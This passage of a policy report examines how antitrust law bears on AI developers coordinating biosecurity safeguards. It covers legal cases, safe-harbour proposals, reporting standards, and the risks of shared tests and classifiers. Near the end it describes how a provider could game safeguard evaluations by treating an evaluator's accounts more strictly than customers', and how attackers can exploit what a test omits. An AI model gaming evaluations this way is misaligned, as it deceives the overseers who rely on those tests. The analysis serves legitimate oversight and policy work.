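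A company acting alone can't break section 1. If Anthropic decides to block questions about immune evasion, and OpenAI notices and does the same, neither has agreed to anything. But a court can infer an agreement from what companies do. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a July ruling that revived a lawsuit against casino hotels in Atlantic City. The hotels had allegedly fed their private room prices and occupancy figures into the same pricing software and mostly followed its recommendations. Another court had dismissed a similar case about Las Vegas. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), both rulings depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. AI providers would be taking a similar risk if they sent their blocking thresholds to one classifier vendor and then all adopted the threshold it recommended.

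A group boycott is an agreement between rivals not to deal with someone. The Supreme Court once condemned most boycotts outright. Since *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), it has mainly reserved outright condemnation for boycotts by companies that have market power or control something a competitor needs. The largest AI developers might well meet that test.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements between companies, decisions by trade associations, and "concerted practices", which are coordination without a formal agreement. It lists limiting technical development as an example of prohibited conduct. An agreement is exempt if the companies prove that it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place.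 The European Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

American companies also risk private lawsuits, in which successful plaintiffs recover three times their loss. If 10 million subscribers sued, and a jury found that an unlawful agreement had made each subscription worth $1 a month less for a year, the loss would be $120 million and the award $360 million. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies in the agreement.

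### The engineers' public-safety defence

An AI developer's natural defence is that it made the agreement to prevent a catastrophe. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients couldn't compare prices. The society argued that competing on price would lead to cheap, careless engineering, which "would be dangerous to the public health, safety, and welfare".

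The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already chosen competition as the general rule, so only Congress could grant the society an exception. The Court therefore did not need to decide whether cheap engineering was dangerous.

A company could distinguish a biosecurity agreement from the engineers' ban, which applied to every project, simple or complex. An agreement about safeguards could cover only a short list of requests that no honest customer needs answered. The Court also accepted that some professional rules might promote competition, and a company could argue that hospitals and universities will buy more AI services if they trust the safeguards. But the main benefit of stopping a bioweapon goes to people who may never use the product, and the rule of reason was not designed for weighing that kind of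 benefit.

Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) suggests that a court might be more lenient toward restrictions meant to prevent catastrophic harm to outsiders, though he doubts a developer's lawyers would want to rely on that. An unnamed contributor to *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of competition experts assembled by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, thinks the 1978 decision arguably rules out any such balancing. The same contributor warns that if safety can excuse a restriction, companies will soon offer other social goals as excuses.

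A pending case may test the argument. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for it and the heads of the other three endorsed the idea. In their complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to what the Court told the engineers. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) or to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI,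 SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Several executives praised the same essay on the same day, but that may only show that they share an opinion. The case is about the pace of development in general, so a ruling would not settle how the law treats biological safeguards.

### Four agreements about biosecurity

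Agreements to share information about threats are the easiest of these to defend. When Anthropic found the relay network in the chikungunya case, it could have told its competitors which accounts and network addresses to look for. In a 1925 case, the Supreme Court allowed cement manufacturers to exchange information about customers who were obtaining cement by fraud or had not paid their debts. There was no evidence that the manufacturers had agreed on what to do with the names. Providers would be in a similar position if they exchanged evidence of misuse and each decided for itself whether to close an account.

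The antitrust risk grows when a discussion of safety moves into commercial plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes threat indicators, model vulnerabilities and incident reports from release dates, training budgets and deployment plans, which competitors could use to stop competing. An engineer could easily report that a certain prompt defeats a classifier, which is safety information, and mention in the same phone call that the fix will delay next month's model, which is commercial information.

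Adopting one taxonomy is a form of standard-setting, which courts usually judge case by case because standards often help customers. But some of the people writing a standard may use it against a competitor. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel tubing for electrical wires learned that a fire-safety association was about to approve plastic tubing. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a steel company, even though the association's rules had allowed the recruits to vote.

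A taxonomy of dangerous biology could be misused in the same way. If closed providers included a statement that no open-weight model can meet the standard, they might be right about the risk, but they would also shut out a competitor. The taxonomy would be easier to defend if open-weight developers and biologists had helped write it, and if any provider could depart from it.

Agreeing not to release a model without a given safeguard is riskier, because the companies would be promising each other to keep products off the market. The closest proposal that lawyers have studied is a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause work on models that fail a test for dangerous capabilities. Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves:

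- If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and orders the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct pact. But one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
- If the developers sign a pausing agreement with each other, a court might condemn it outright as a limit on output.

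To make an agreement on safeguards work, developers would want written commitments, notice of each other's test results and penalties for cheating. Each of these is also evidence of an agreement between competitors, which makes the agreement easier to prosecute.

A safeguard requirement is milder than a pause, since a company can release its model as soon as it has installed the safeguard. In 1999 the European Commission exempted a similar agreement, under which washing-machine makers that together sold over 90% of the machines in Europe would stop producing the least energy-efficient models. The Commission counted the environmental benefits, but it also found that buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills. A researcher whose chatbot refuses more questions gets no such saving, so AI developers would have to justify their agreement more by its benefit to everyone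 else.

Jointly refusing a customer carries the most obvious risk, because it is a boycott. Many judges would be reluctant to punish companies for turning away a suspected weapons-maker. But in 1941 the Supreme Court refused to let dress designers police the copying of their designs by boycotting shops that sold the copies. The Court said the boycott would have been unlawful even if copying had been illegal.

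Providers may also have a commercial motive for refusing a customer. OpenAI sells its own model for life-science research, so a start-up that builds protein-design software on models from OpenAI and other companies is both its customer and a possible competitor. If the large providers jointly cut off the start-up over a suspicious request, it could plausibly claim that they wanted to remove a rival. The shared vetting list discussed earlier is open to the same claim if every provider must follow a denial. Providers would be safer if they shared the evidence behind a denial and each decided for itself. If a government orders providers to refuse a named customer, they need no agreement because they are obeying the law.

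### Two agreements that made cars dirtier

Companies have used cooperation on safety and pollution to avoid doing more about either. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over smog controls. The department alleged that since 1953 the carmakers had agreed to develop the equipment jointly, share the patents, and install new devices only on dates they all accepted. Under such an agreement, no carmaker could gain an advantage over the others by selling a cleaner car.

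According to the government, the carmakers used this arrangement to stall. In 1964 they told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. The state then approved four devices made by outside companies, which triggered a legal requirement for exhaust controls on 1966 models. The carmakers met it with their own equipment. They settled the lawsuit later in 1969 without admitting anything, and no court ever tested the allegations. The settlement barred them from agreeing to hold back pollution controls.

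The European case is better established, because the companies admitted the facts. In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded between 2009 and 2014 over AdBlue, a liquid that diesel cars inject into their exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. The carmakers agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should go between refills. This assured each of them that the others would not clean exhaust much better than the law required. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen about €875 million in total, while Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

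The agreement would have been unlawful even if all the cars had met the legal limit, because it discouraged each company from doing better than the limit required. AI providers could easily make a similar agreement. If four providers each expected to spend heavily on a better classifier, they could reassure one another that their present ones were good enough. Each would then save the money without looking careless next to the others, and an outsider would see only that all four met the common minimum.

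The Commission accepted some of the carmakers' cooperation, namely their work on a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks, quality standards for the liquid and shared dosing software. Common test prompts and reporting formats are like the filler neck, since they let companies work with the same materials while still competing with each other.

Both car cases show the legal risk of agreeing to limit how much companies do. They provide little evidence against an agreement to do more than the law requires, like the one between the washing-machine makers. But American law does not treat every voluntary minimum as harmless, since the engineers could have described their ban on price competition as a minimum standard of care.

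### Shared databases and accountability

Competition law is mostly about price, output and quality, so an agreement can comply with it and still leave a few companies with too much unsupervised power. In *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues this about social media. Her main example is a database of "hashes", or digital fingerprints, of terrorist images and videos, begun by Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. When one member identifies such a file, it can add the hash, and the others can then find copies on their own services.

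Douek accepts that platforms sometimes need to cooperate. She objects that outsiders cannot see what the database contains, so they cannot tell whether it includes news footage or evidence of war crimes. A person whose video disappears from several platforms may never learn that they all relied on the same entry. Smaller platforms, which can't afford many reviewers, may adopt the judgements of the largest. The decision may have been one reviewer's opinion, but it looks like a consensus because several companies have removed the video.

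She contrasts terrorist material with images of child sexual abuse, for which a similar database already existed. The law defines such images fairly clearly and hardly anyone defends them, whereas people disagree about what counts as promoting terrorism. Biology has both clear and disputed cases. Nobody legitimately needs a complete recipe for making a virus more lethal, but immunologists and security officials may disagree about whether an AI should answer a question on immune evasion.

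Her argument is harder to answer for biology than for social media in one respect, because biology requires some secrecy. Social media companies could publish far more about their database than they do, but a detailed list of dangerous techniques and the requests that providers have learned to block would help an attacker. Since the affected researchers can't inspect the list, outside auditors are more important. An auditor could check a sample of entries and publish the share it considered mistaken without revealing the entries themselves.

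The term "cartel" is partly a metaphor for such arrangements. Douek does not claim that the terrorism database is necessarily illegal, and winning an antitrust suit would not give a wrongly blocked user an explanation or an appeal. Splitting up the database might not help either, since separate companies can be just as secretive.

### Whether the law deters useful cooperation

Many people in AI safety worry that companies avoid harmless cooperation because their lawyers fear a lawsuit. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that this can happen even if the fear is mistaken. Lawyers get little credit for approving a lawful meeting, but approving an unlawful one may cost the company a lot of money.

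The example that advocates cite most is a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones already released. Testing a model before release would be more useful for biosecurity, because the developer could still fix the safeguards before anyone misused it. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, raises the possibility that the companies left out unreleased models because they feared regulators. They may simply have wanted to keep unfinished products secret from a competitor. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) later repeated his suggestion in a submission to the US agencies to illustrate the harm legal uncertainty does, but it offered no new evidence about the companies' reasons.

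Better evidence comes from the Frontier Model Forum, through which developers share information about risks. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified about distillation, the copying of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes him as saying that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it "given existing antitrust concerns". Distillation matters for biosecurity because the copied model may have the original's knowledge of virology without its refusals, filters or account checks.

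Meserole represents the companies that would benefit from looser rules, and the Just Security article comes from people who developed a legislative proposal for this problem. They also concede that commercial pressure and personal rivalries keep the companies from cooperating. Still, Meserole's account is specific and describes a conversation that the members had good reason to want.

Other evidence suggests that the law permits more cooperation than the companies' lawyers fear. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation, though they were unsure how much they could lawfully share. In September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the three companies had been discussing safety for several weeks and did not need an antitrust waiver for those talks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI,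 Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Evan Miller, a practising lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers can lawfully do more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

Competition law probably deters some cooperation between AI developers, but mostly joint action. Companies already share information about threats, though cautiously. Countering distillation might require them to restrict the same customers or delay the same releases, and their lawyers have better reasons to object to that than to sharing information.

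### What the US agencies have done

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce American competition law. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. In February 2026 they opened a public inquiry into what new guidelines should contain. ICLE and several other research and advocacy groups asked for guidance covering AI safety or security.

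In April Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said of AI that he was open to "creative solutions" but that his division still had to stop unlawful collaborations. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that he declined to comment on the companies' joint work against distillation. The agencies were still revising the guidelines on 1 July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

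On 12 September, Amodei's essay asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Three days later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the large developers wanted protection from new competitors. Two former Biden administration officials were also unconvinced. Lina Khan, who had chaired the FTC, said existing laws already dealt with dangerous products, and Jonathan Kanter, who had run the antitrust division, said legitimate cooperation on safety was already legal and needed no exemption.

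Stanley Woodward, who by then headed the antitrust division, was more welcoming. *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says* (Nylen, 2026) reports that the administration was considering updating its guidance on cybersecurity. Woodward promised a meeting to any leading developer with a concern, but none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators. Koenig describes their request as a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than Amodei had asked for in his essay.

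At the start of December 2026, neither agency appeared to have issued a statement about AI safety or new guidelines. Most experts on the Chamber of Commerce's November panel opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One recalled a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". The Chamber did not name its panellists, so readers cannot check whether any work for an AI company.

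Developers can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge a particular plan. A letter often takes months, which is too slow for a company that needs to warn others about a new jailbreak. But companies could request one in advance for a standing arrangement that specifies what they will share, who will receive it and what recipients may do with it. An engineer could then report a jailbreak the same day without asking a lawyer.

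### What the proposed safe harbours leave out

A safe harbour is a rule that protects certain agreements from challenge. The proposals for AI differ mainly in which agreements they would leave unprotected:

| Proposal | Threat information | One taxonomy | No release without a safeguard | Joint refusal of a customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance like the 2014 cybersecurity statement | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
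| Market-share limit of 20% or 25% | Small groups only | Small groups only | Probably not | Probably not |
| Existing law on joint research | Partly | Partly | No | Probably not |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Yes | Probably | Yes, for delays | Unclear |

The model for guidance is a 2014 statement in which the two agencies said that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing technical information about cyberattacks. Similar guidance on biosecurity could cover information about jailbreaks, suspicious accounts and methods of disguising a request. It would be quick to issue and easy to amend. But it would not bind private plaintiffs or state governments, although a court might find it persuasive. Companies were still uncertain after the 2014 statement, so Congress passed a law the following year to protect such sharing.

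ICLE wants the agencies to restore a safe harbour from the old guidelines for collaborations whose members together hold no more than 20% of the market, and to add a 25% limit for joint research, as in the European Union. Such limits protect companies too small to harm competition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together would almost certainly exceed either limit, so the safe harbour would not protect an agreement covering most of the chatbots an attacker might try. The old version also excluded any agreement that courts condemn outright, and ICLE would keep that exclusion.

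The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying project case by case, and companies that notify the government pay only actual damages if they lose, rather than triple damages. A joint study of how classifiers fail might qualify, but the Act excludes agreements to limit output. Felstead suggests that Congress extend it to limits that demonstrably reduce a risk, subject to a time limit and public review. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, describes such existing protections as only partial for companies that want to slow development together.

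The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which two senators and two representatives introduced on 23 July 2026, goes furthest. One of its six categories of risk is an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon. The bill would let companies address such a risk by sharing information, assisting each other and coordinating delays in developing or releasing a model. They would have to notify the Justice Department before any coordinated delay, and the department could ask a court to stop conduct that was likely to make the risk worse. In September Bloomberg reported, citing one unnamed person, that the bill had become part of an annual defence bill.

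A company that relied on the Act would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and solely to address the risk. This requirement is a sensible guard against another smog-control cartel, but it may exclude the agreement that the arbitrage argument supports. Providers want a common minimum partly so that strict companies don't lose customers to lax ones, and a plaintiff could use any email that mentioned those customers as evidence of a second, commercial purpose. The company would also have to make its case after being sued, so the Act would reduce its chance of losing a lawsuit more than its chance of facing one.

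Just Security's account of the Act doesn't say whether companies could agree to refuse the same customer. Leaving such agreements out would be reasonable, because providers can already share the evidence and decide separately. A company that is really trying to keep a dangerous user out loses little by deciding on its own.

Congress could avoid the problem by requiring every provider to have the safeguard. As Felstead notes, companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. The requirement would also cover providers that had refused to join a voluntary agreement, and elected officials, rather than the companies that have to meet it, would set its level. But such a law, like the FRONTIER Act, would be difficult to pass.

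### How small developers fare

Legal uncertainty is hardest on small companies. OpenAI can pay a team of lawyers to review a proposed exchange of information, while a start-up with 20 employees may avoid the exchange altogether. Small developers also don't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the main venue for such exchanges, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A start-up may therefore learn about a new jailbreak weeks after the Forum's members have fixed it, and users whom those companies refuse may turn to its weaker safeguards in the meantime.

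Clearer rules would help with this. The bill would protect companies of any size, and a market-share limit would suit small developers that want to build a classifier together. But small companies have reason to fear what the large ones would do with more freedom to cooperate. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and some smaller technology companies worry that a waiver would strengthen the biggest developers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the large companies' request a ruse. The American Conservative's opinion article *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the costs of regulation would crush new companies and that open-source models may be the biggest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI.

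These critics are right that the large developers stand to gain, but a rule can help incumbents and still be necessary. If an expensive safeguard is the only thing that prevents serious harm, a company that cannot afford it should not release a dangerous model. The large companies could lower the cost by letting anyone use the common test, taxonomy and classifier for free. Their willingness would also help show whether they were trying to improve safety or keep competitors out.

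The most serious danger for a small developer is being unable to get a safety certificate that it needs. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a company that made gas heaters claimed that an industry association had unfairly denied its product a seal of approval. The association's members included rival manufacturers and gas utilities, and the utilities would not supply gas for unapproved heaters, so customers had no reason to buy one. The Supreme Court let the lawsuit proceed. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop AI models and also rent out the computers on which many smaller companies run theirs. If the three agreed not to host any model without a biosecurity certificate from a body they controlled, an open-weight developer could make nearly the same complaint.

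## Which parts of a safeguard to share and which to keep different

Providers can coordinate by only warning each other about suspicious accounts, or go as far as all running the same classifier. The table compares six arrangements on the benefit and costs discussed so far. E marks a judgement that rests mainly on evidence (measurements, past cases or court rulings, some from other fields), and A marks one that rests mainly on argument.

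| Arrangement | Arbitrage gap closed | Failures in common | Where the level may settle | Competition risk | Legitimate researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | None (E) | Some already (E) | Each provider chooses and can relax (E) | None (E) | Can often go elsewhere (E) |
| Shared threat information | A little (A) | Hardly more (A) | No common level (A) | Low (E) | A false accusation can spread (A) |
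| Common reporting | None directly (A) | Hardly more (A) | No common level, and reports can stay thin (E) | Low (A) | Little change (A) |
| Common test with a minimum score | Much, among the providers it covers (A) | More, on whatever the test omits (E) | Perhaps low, but providers can exceed it (E) | Moderate (A) | Depends on which harmless requests the test includes (E) |
| Common taxonomy, separate classifiers | Some (A) | More, on whatever the list omits (E) | Low on disputed topics, and slow to change (A) | Moderate (E) | A mislabelled field meets refusals everywhere (A) |
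| One shared classifier | Most, if every capable provider joins (A) | Nearly all (E) | Low, if providers negotiate the threshold (A) | High (A) | No second opinion (E) |

Without coordination, the gap between the strictest and the most lax models stays at about the 90 points that BioTIER measured. Models in between can become stricter, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, or more permissive, as GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 did, without changing that gap. Separate development doesn't prevent shared failures either. Marshall and colleagues found that most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one dangerous theme, left unnamed for safety. But a company that decides for itself breaks no competition law, and a researcher it refuses can usually find another provider.

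Sharing threat information helps companies guard against known accounts and known jailbreaks. It doesn't help with a provider whose model answers freely, because that provider has no safeguard to repair. Each company keeps its own classifier and sets its own level of strictness, so there are few shared parts that could fail together and the companies have nothing to negotiate. The 1925 cement ruling suggests that the competition risk is low. If one company wrongly flags a researcher's account, others may close her accounts too, although each can review the evidence first.

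Providers can share a reporting format without having to refuse any particular request. The format might embarrass a lax provider or help a hospital choose a careful one, though this hasn't been established. It gives rivals little opportunity to collude because it contains only public facts about past tests. Researchers benefit only if it also covers refusals of legitimate requests.

Requiring a minimum score on a common test would make the laxest covered providers improve, though how much depends on the minimum chosen. Experience with treaties suggests that the minimum will be low if every developer has to agree to it. Developers that set it themselves would also be agreeing on the quality of their products, so the competition risk is smaller if a government or an independent body sets it. For researchers, the choice of test matters as much as the minimum score, because some strict models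 refuse harmless requests at very different rates on BioTIER and RefusalBench.

With a common taxonomy, providers would restrict the same topics but could still enforce the restrictions unevenly. They would also share the taxonomy's omissions and ambiguities, and could misread it in the same way, as separately built coding agents have misread the same specification. Negotiators who need unanimity will tend to omit disputed topics and fail to remove mistaken entries. Companies may also try to shape the list to suit their own interests, as when steel makers packed a standards meeting to keep out plastic tubing.

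A shared classifier closes most of the gap if every capable provider adopts it with the same threshold, but very little if a lax provider stays out. A flaw in it would affect every provider that uses it, just as one faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers at many companies. If providers set their own thresholds, part of the gap would reopen, but a common threshold is the kind of agreement that most worries competition lawyers. Experiments with shared training data and shared models suggest that a shared classifier would also wrongly refuse the same researchers at every provider.

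The two most developed proposals for common rules would standardise how companies measure and report, and leave each company to build its own safeguard.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026) starts from the lack of any agreed way to judge whether a safeguard works, how it compares with another company's, or how much stronger it should become as models improve. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, groups its seven recommendations under four principles:

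| Principle | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| Comparability (1–2) | Report results on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk, together with false alarms on harmless prompts. Report in a standard way how easily users can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do. |
| Deployment (3) | Report on each major way of offering the model, instead of once per model. |
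| Change over time (4–5) | Specify how requirements rise as the model gives more help with biology. Report how the company reassesses its safeguards after new findings. |
| Legitimate science (6–7) | Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable. Add other oversight wherever the model itself becomes less strict. |

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 show why the third recommendation matters. They are the same model with different safeguards, so a single score for "the model" would misdescribe at least one of them. Wintermute and colleagues similarly argue that an assistant open to anyone should not be held to the same standard as a platform for verified life scientists. They label each test task by biosafety level, type of organism or toxin, and type of risk, so that a developer can choose which refusals suit which users.

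Reporting on each deployment separately also matters for arbitrage, where an attacker looks for the least protected way into a capable model. That may be a hosting company's version or an overlooked access route. A rule that required testing only the main chatbot would leave those routes untested.

GovAI's fourth recommendation is that safeguard requirements should rise within a tier as models become more useful to attackers. Companies' own policies sort models into a few broad tiers, so a model can become more dangerous while its requirements stay the same. Marshall and colleagues note that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 the protections it uses for models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons. Anthropic also said that, without safeguards, Opus 4.8 would probably match or exceed its predecessor's relevant abilities, but that it did not reach the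 next threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon.

If the parties agreed on a schedule in advance, they would not have to negotiate over every new model. But someone would have to measure how much each model helps, and laboratory trials with people are slow and expensive. The schedule would probably rely instead on benchmark scores, which measure practical help only indirectly.

GovAI concedes that its recommendations are not a complete plan. Most current tests examine the model and its filters, and leave out identity checks and the monitoring of accounts. The report therefore sketches composite "safeguard levels", which would combine the results for all these parts and state whether a deployment is adequate against a given type of attacker. Under such a scheme, strict identity checks could make up for a permissive model, which is sensible for a vetted laboratory. The difficulty would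 be deciding how much each part should count. A developer with weak filters and good identity checks would argue for weights that suited it, so the bargaining over levels would start again. (The report has not been through formal peer review.)

### A common format for reports

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, address a narrower problem. When companies release a model, they often publish the results of tests of its chemical and biological abilities, but they leave out details that a reader would need to judge those results. STREAM is a checklist and a three-page template for such reports, drawn up after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and campaign groups. Its criteria fall into six groups:

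- which threat the test is relevant to, and what score would cause concern;
- how many questions it contains and how the testers graded the answers;
- which version of the model they tested, and how hard they tried to bring out its abilities;
- how the model scored, and how uncertain the score is;
- how human experts, or some other point of comparison, scored;
- what the company concluded, and what result would have proved it wrong.

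These tests measure how dangerous a model could be, whereas GovAI's report is about how well safeguards contain that danger. One criterion, on which safeguards were active during testing, connects the two. A company that tests a model with its refusals switched on may report little virology ability, when a jailbreak would reveal a lot.

Some details would help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving those out of the public report, showing them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and printing that body's statement in the report.

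Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had also co-written STREAM, then applied its checklist to three company reports published in spring 2025, before the checklist existed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* covers OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least in part by at least one report, and eight of those were met fully. No report met the other seven, which include giving an example question and stating what result would overturn the report's conclusions.

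A missing detail can hide a difference between models. All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's test of whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work. OpenAI used an easier version with one correct choice per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older model o1. A reader would conclude that o3 was no better at virology. When SecureBio later ran its recommended version, which requires finding every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

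Google's report left out human experts' scores. Reed and colleagues added them and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and came close on the other three, though the experts took the harder version of the virology test. The three models are now old, and the companies may report more today. Reed and colleagues also chose companies that were among the most open, so others probably disclosed less.

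STREAM covers the quality of reports, not the quality of the tests or safeguards, so a company could meet every criterion while describing a model that never refuses a request. Better reports would still help identify which permissive models are capable enough to matter, since refusal benchmarks don't measure capability.

### When developers build for the test

Developers who share a test can still use different methods, but they all have a reason to do well on the same questions. If five developers train their classifiers on prompts like those in the test, all five may end up weak on whatever the test doesn't cover.

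Studies suggest that general-purpose classifiers' scores on known tests can greatly overstate how well they handle new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares results on 1,300 published prompts with results on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the published prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy on the new ones was only 33.8%. Part of that drop is probably because the new prompts were less openly harmful and so harder to classify.

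*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a classifier called protectai-v2 scored perfectly on a test that overlapped with public data and zero on 200 prompts it had not seen. A drop this large may mean that the two sets contain different kinds of attack, as well as that the classifier had memorised the first set. Neither study concerns biology, and neither shows that rival companies' classifiers came to miss the same requests.

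Suppose five providers each miss 20% of dangerous requests, and their errors are independent. A new test covers four-fifths of the dangerous topics. The providers work hard on those topics, but they move staff away from the rest and relax their thresholds there to please researchers.

| | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Each provider's misses on tested topics | 20% | 2% |
| Each provider's misses on untested topics | 20% | 40% |
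| Each provider's misses overall | 20% | 9.6% |
| Requests that at least one provider answers, all topics | 67% | 26% |
| Requests that at least one provider answers, untested topics | 67% | 92% |

The test makes it much harder to get help for someone who asks about dangerous topics at random, but easier for someone who works out what the test omits. Whether the test was worth having depends on how many attackers can work that out and how soon the test's developers fix the omissions.

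Common tests can also find gaps left when developers build safeguards separately. Marshall and colleagues found the theme that nearly every model answered by putting the same questions to 52 models and sorting the results by theme. The four strictest models, all from Anthropic, refused 94–96% of the restricted prompts overall but answered as many as 83% of the prompts on that theme. Judging by these figures, the theme contains only about a dozen prompts, so it barely affects the total. A model could therefore meet a required 95% refusal rate overall while answering almost everything on one dangerous subject. Reporting results by risk category, as GovAI requests, would expose this, and a regulator could set a minimum refusal rate for each category. However, the developers may have considered the theme and judged it less dangerous than SecureBio did.

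Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that uniform approaches could create "shared blind spots", and that developers with access to BioTIER could train on it. They withheld some prompts to detect such training. SecureBio's statement of principles describes further protections for its tests. SecureBio compares models' scores on withheld and shared questions, and adds "canary strings", unique pieces of text that help it find leaked copies. It also forbids companies to train on the material, and gives them only summary scores so that they can't tune a model to particular questions.

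These measures work well against memorisation but do less to fix a test that is too narrow, because the withheld questions usually come from the same writers and list of topics. Secrecy also makes repair harder, because a developer that learns only its total score doesn't know what to fix. The evaluator should therefore reveal scores by theme and keep the questions private. Even then, a provider whose system answers a withheld question may still have that question in its logs.

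Using several evaluators with different methods would be a better remedy for narrow evaluation. Kimi K2.6 got almost opposite results on BioTIER and RefusalBench, a difference that neither would have revealed alone. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has helped set up a working group of evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

However, evaluators can be less independent than their number suggests. SecureBio wrote BioTIER and the virology test in all three model reports, supplied two of STREAM's eight authors, and gives the NTI group technical advice. According to its *2025 in Review*, it also gave AI companies training data and lists of dangerous topics that were used to design several frontier models. If those lists omitted a danger, the companies' safeguards and the tests of those safeguards could both miss it. SecureBio developed BioTIER's taxonomy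 with several outside organisations, which lowers that risk, but a second evaluator should still write its list without starting from SecureBio's.

Evaluators can also replace some of the questions each time. They would need to keep a fixed portion so that this year's scores could be compared with last year's, but developers would gradually learn what was in it.

A safeguard may also change after it passes, as BioTIER's July retest showed, and expiry dates address this weakness. A company should have to repeat the test after any substantial change, and the evaluator should run some tests without warning. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, as a warning. An AI provider could likewise treat an evaluator's account more strictly than a customer's. Testing through ordinary accounts would prevent this, but a provider with good monitoring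 should ban any account that keeps asking about weapons. The evaluator would therefore need an agreement that lets it open accounts the provider's safety staff can't recognise.

### Developers that cannot build their own classifier

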